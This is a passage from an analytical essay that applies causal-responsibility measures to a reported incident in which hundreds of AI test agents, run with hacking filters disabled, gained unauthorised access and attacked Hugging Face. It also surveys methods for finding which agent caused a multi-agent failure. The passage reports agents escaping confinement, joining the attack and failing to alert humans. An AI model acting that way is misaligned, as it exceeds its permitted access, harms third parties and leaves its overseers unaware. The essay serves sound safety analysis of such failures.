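The difference matters most to a developer deciding whether to run a test. Suppose a company launches 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of joining an attack that needs 100. If the agents decide independently, about ten will join, and the chance that at least 100 do is less than 10⁻⁶⁰. If they all have the same disposition, either all of them join or none does, so the chance is 1%. A company that wrongly assumes independence will therefore think a dangerous test is safe. The launch is pivotal whenever the attack succeeds, so the company's degree of blame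 for launching the agents is 0.01 if they share a disposition and practically 0 if they decide independently.

Launching more copies also lowers each agent's degree of responsibility, just as adding supporters in a vote lowers each supporter's. But the extra copies make the attack harder to stop, and the company chose to launch them. Adding up the agents' small degrees of responsibility would leave out that choice and its effect.

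### What OpenAI could have changed

Besides T, OpenAI controlled which safeguards to use, how securely to separate the agents, how many to launch and when to stop them. If changing any one of these choices would have prevented the attack, that choice has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other choices do not reduce it.

OpenAI's choice of safeguards may well have been decisive. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards and had turned off the filters that normally block help with hacking. METR did not investigate whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Developers may need to turn such filters off to measure a model's full hacking ability, but they then depend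 more on keeping the agents confined.

OpenAI also had evidence that its confinement of the agents was weak. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company found that the agents' behaviour began more than two months before the attack, and concluded that it was a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as much as of security. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests and dealt with a weakness that had given agents unauthorised access to an internal system, then let testing resume on 7 July.

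This case is like that of the doctor who had not read about a drug's dangers. How much OpenAI is to blame for resuming the tests depends on what it should have believed on 7 July, when the earlier access gave it more reason to expect another escape than it would have had in April. Its attempt to fix the problem counts in its favour, but repairing one weakness does not change a model's tendency to look for others.

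The agents can be much more responsible for failing to report the attack than for joining it. METR searched the agents' records and found three to six that considered alerting a human, but none did. If one timely alert would have stopped the attack, every agent that knew about it and stayed silent was pivotal. Each then has a degree of responsibility of 1 for not reporting, even if its degree for joining is only 1/700. The agent that refused to join also has a degree of 1 if it could have reported what it saw.

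Some agents saw no way to report anything, and one decided that reporting exposed login details was not its task. A modeller could rule out the contingency in which these agents raise the alarm, as Halpern rules out the one in which the 99 doctors not assigned to Billy treat him. But a developer should want reporting to be normal. If every agent had a simple way to reach a person and were trained to use it, stopping an attack would require only one agent to act differently instead of hundreds.

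### Assigning fault to agents that act in turn

In most systems with several agents, a developer wants to know which one to fix. Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic developed a method for this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their model, agents act over several rounds, and chance may affect what happens.

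The degree of responsibility that gave Suzy 1/2 for breaking the bottle also allows for agents that act more than once. Each cause gives an agent a value equal to the number of its own actions in the cause divided by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree is the highest of these values. If each copy in the Hugging Face attack counts as a separate agent and one copy was enough, each contributed one of 700 actions and gets 1/700. If all 700 copies count as one agent, that agent contributed every action and gets 1. This matches the degree of T, without adding a variable for the model.

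Agents that react to events create another problem for the but-for test. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water. He poisons it the first time, so he leaves it alone the second time. If he had not poisoned it the first time, he would have done so the second. By the but-for test, the cause of death is the first poisoning together with his *not* poisoning the water the second time, which is absurd.

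Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore let an action be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. The assassin would have seen unpoisoned water at his second chance, so his action then belongs to the contingency, and the first poisoning is now the cause. The contingency still counts towards the total, so his degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1, which means the more determined assassin counts as less responsible.

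They fix this by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins get a responsibility of 1. They also average over many causes instead of using only the most favourable one. The correction seems right for AI agents too, because an agent that would have tried again after failing should not be less responsible for succeeding the first time. But if each copy counts as a separate agent, the correction does not apply when another copy would have tried instead. This is another reason to count the copies together when judging the model.

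They tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two. One five-round game ended in a draw, and they found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency that would have changed the result, even though they considered only combinations of up to four actions. Correcting the standard definitions for problems like the assassin's sometimes changed the players' degrees of responsibility substantially. The method required searching every alternative action and knowing the players' strategies and the chance events, which is much easier in a card game than in an attack by hundreds of agents.

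### Searching for the decisive error

Developers often have only a log of what the agents did. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the *decisive error* in such logs. They define this as a mistake by one agent at one step that, if corrected, would turn the team's failure into success. If there are several, they choose the earliest.

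The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Giving a model the whole log at once was the best automated way to identify the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

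Those tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites a later method, RAFFLES, that also uses a model's reasoning to assign faults. But METR still found GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable when it relied on the model to analyse about 1,300 records of the Hugging Face agents, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. The model made mistakes and often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing.

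Better models would still leave open what to look for when no single error was decisive. Suppose two agents on a team each make a mistake that would ruin the result by itself. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the other, so on a strict reading of the definition neither error is decisive and the method has nothing to return. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

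The definition can also be read more generously, because Zhang and colleagues adjust the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". If this means also correcting the second agent's unrelated mistake, the first mistake becomes decisive and the second does not. The first agent then takes all the blame because it acted earlier. In the Hugging Face attack, no joiner would be at fault under the strict reading, but under the generous one the first joiner could be blamed for what the other 699 did.

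The experts had to name one agent for every failure, so the data can't be used to test whether a method identifies cases where several agents were each enough to cause the failure. Naming one agent is reasonable if a developer only wants to know where to start repairs, but fixing that agent may leave the team still failing. A better method would return the smallest sets of errors whose correction would have prevented the failure, and report when there are several such sets.

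### How hard the exact degree is to compute

Finding the smallest set can be very difficult. Chockler and Halpern proved that, under the original definition, computing a degree of responsibility is complete for the class FP^(Σ₂ᵖ[log n]), where n is the size of the problem. Roughly, a computer could find the degree quickly if it could get answers to a small number of very hard yes-or-no questions. Each question is whether some contingency with at most a given number of changes works for every way of returning other variables to their actual values.

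For 700 agents, Chockler and Halpern's binary search needs only ten questions, but answering them can be hard. The 699 agents other than the one being judged can each join or hold back, which gives more than 10²¹⁰ combinations. Every known method requires an impractically long search in some models.

The result describes the worst case, though, and many practical cases are much easier. When the agents are interchangeable, only the number that joins matters, and the formula 1/(701 − m) gives the answer. Even in a complicated case, finding one suitable contingency gives a lower bound on an agent's degree, but proving that no smaller contingency exists is hard. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising alternatives instead of checking them all, and calculates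 degrees from the causes it finds. If the search misses the smallest cause, the agent's degree may come out too low.

Chockler and Halpern's complexity result for the degree of blame assumes someone has already listed the situations the agent considers possible. If a developer is unsure whether each of 700 agents will join, that list has 2⁷⁰⁰ entries, so any practical estimate has to use a sample or treat similar agents as a group.

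For the Hugging Face attack, the missing facts are a bigger obstacle than the calculation. One could estimate m by repeating the test in a secure simulation with fewer agents, but OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident, and METR could not run it.
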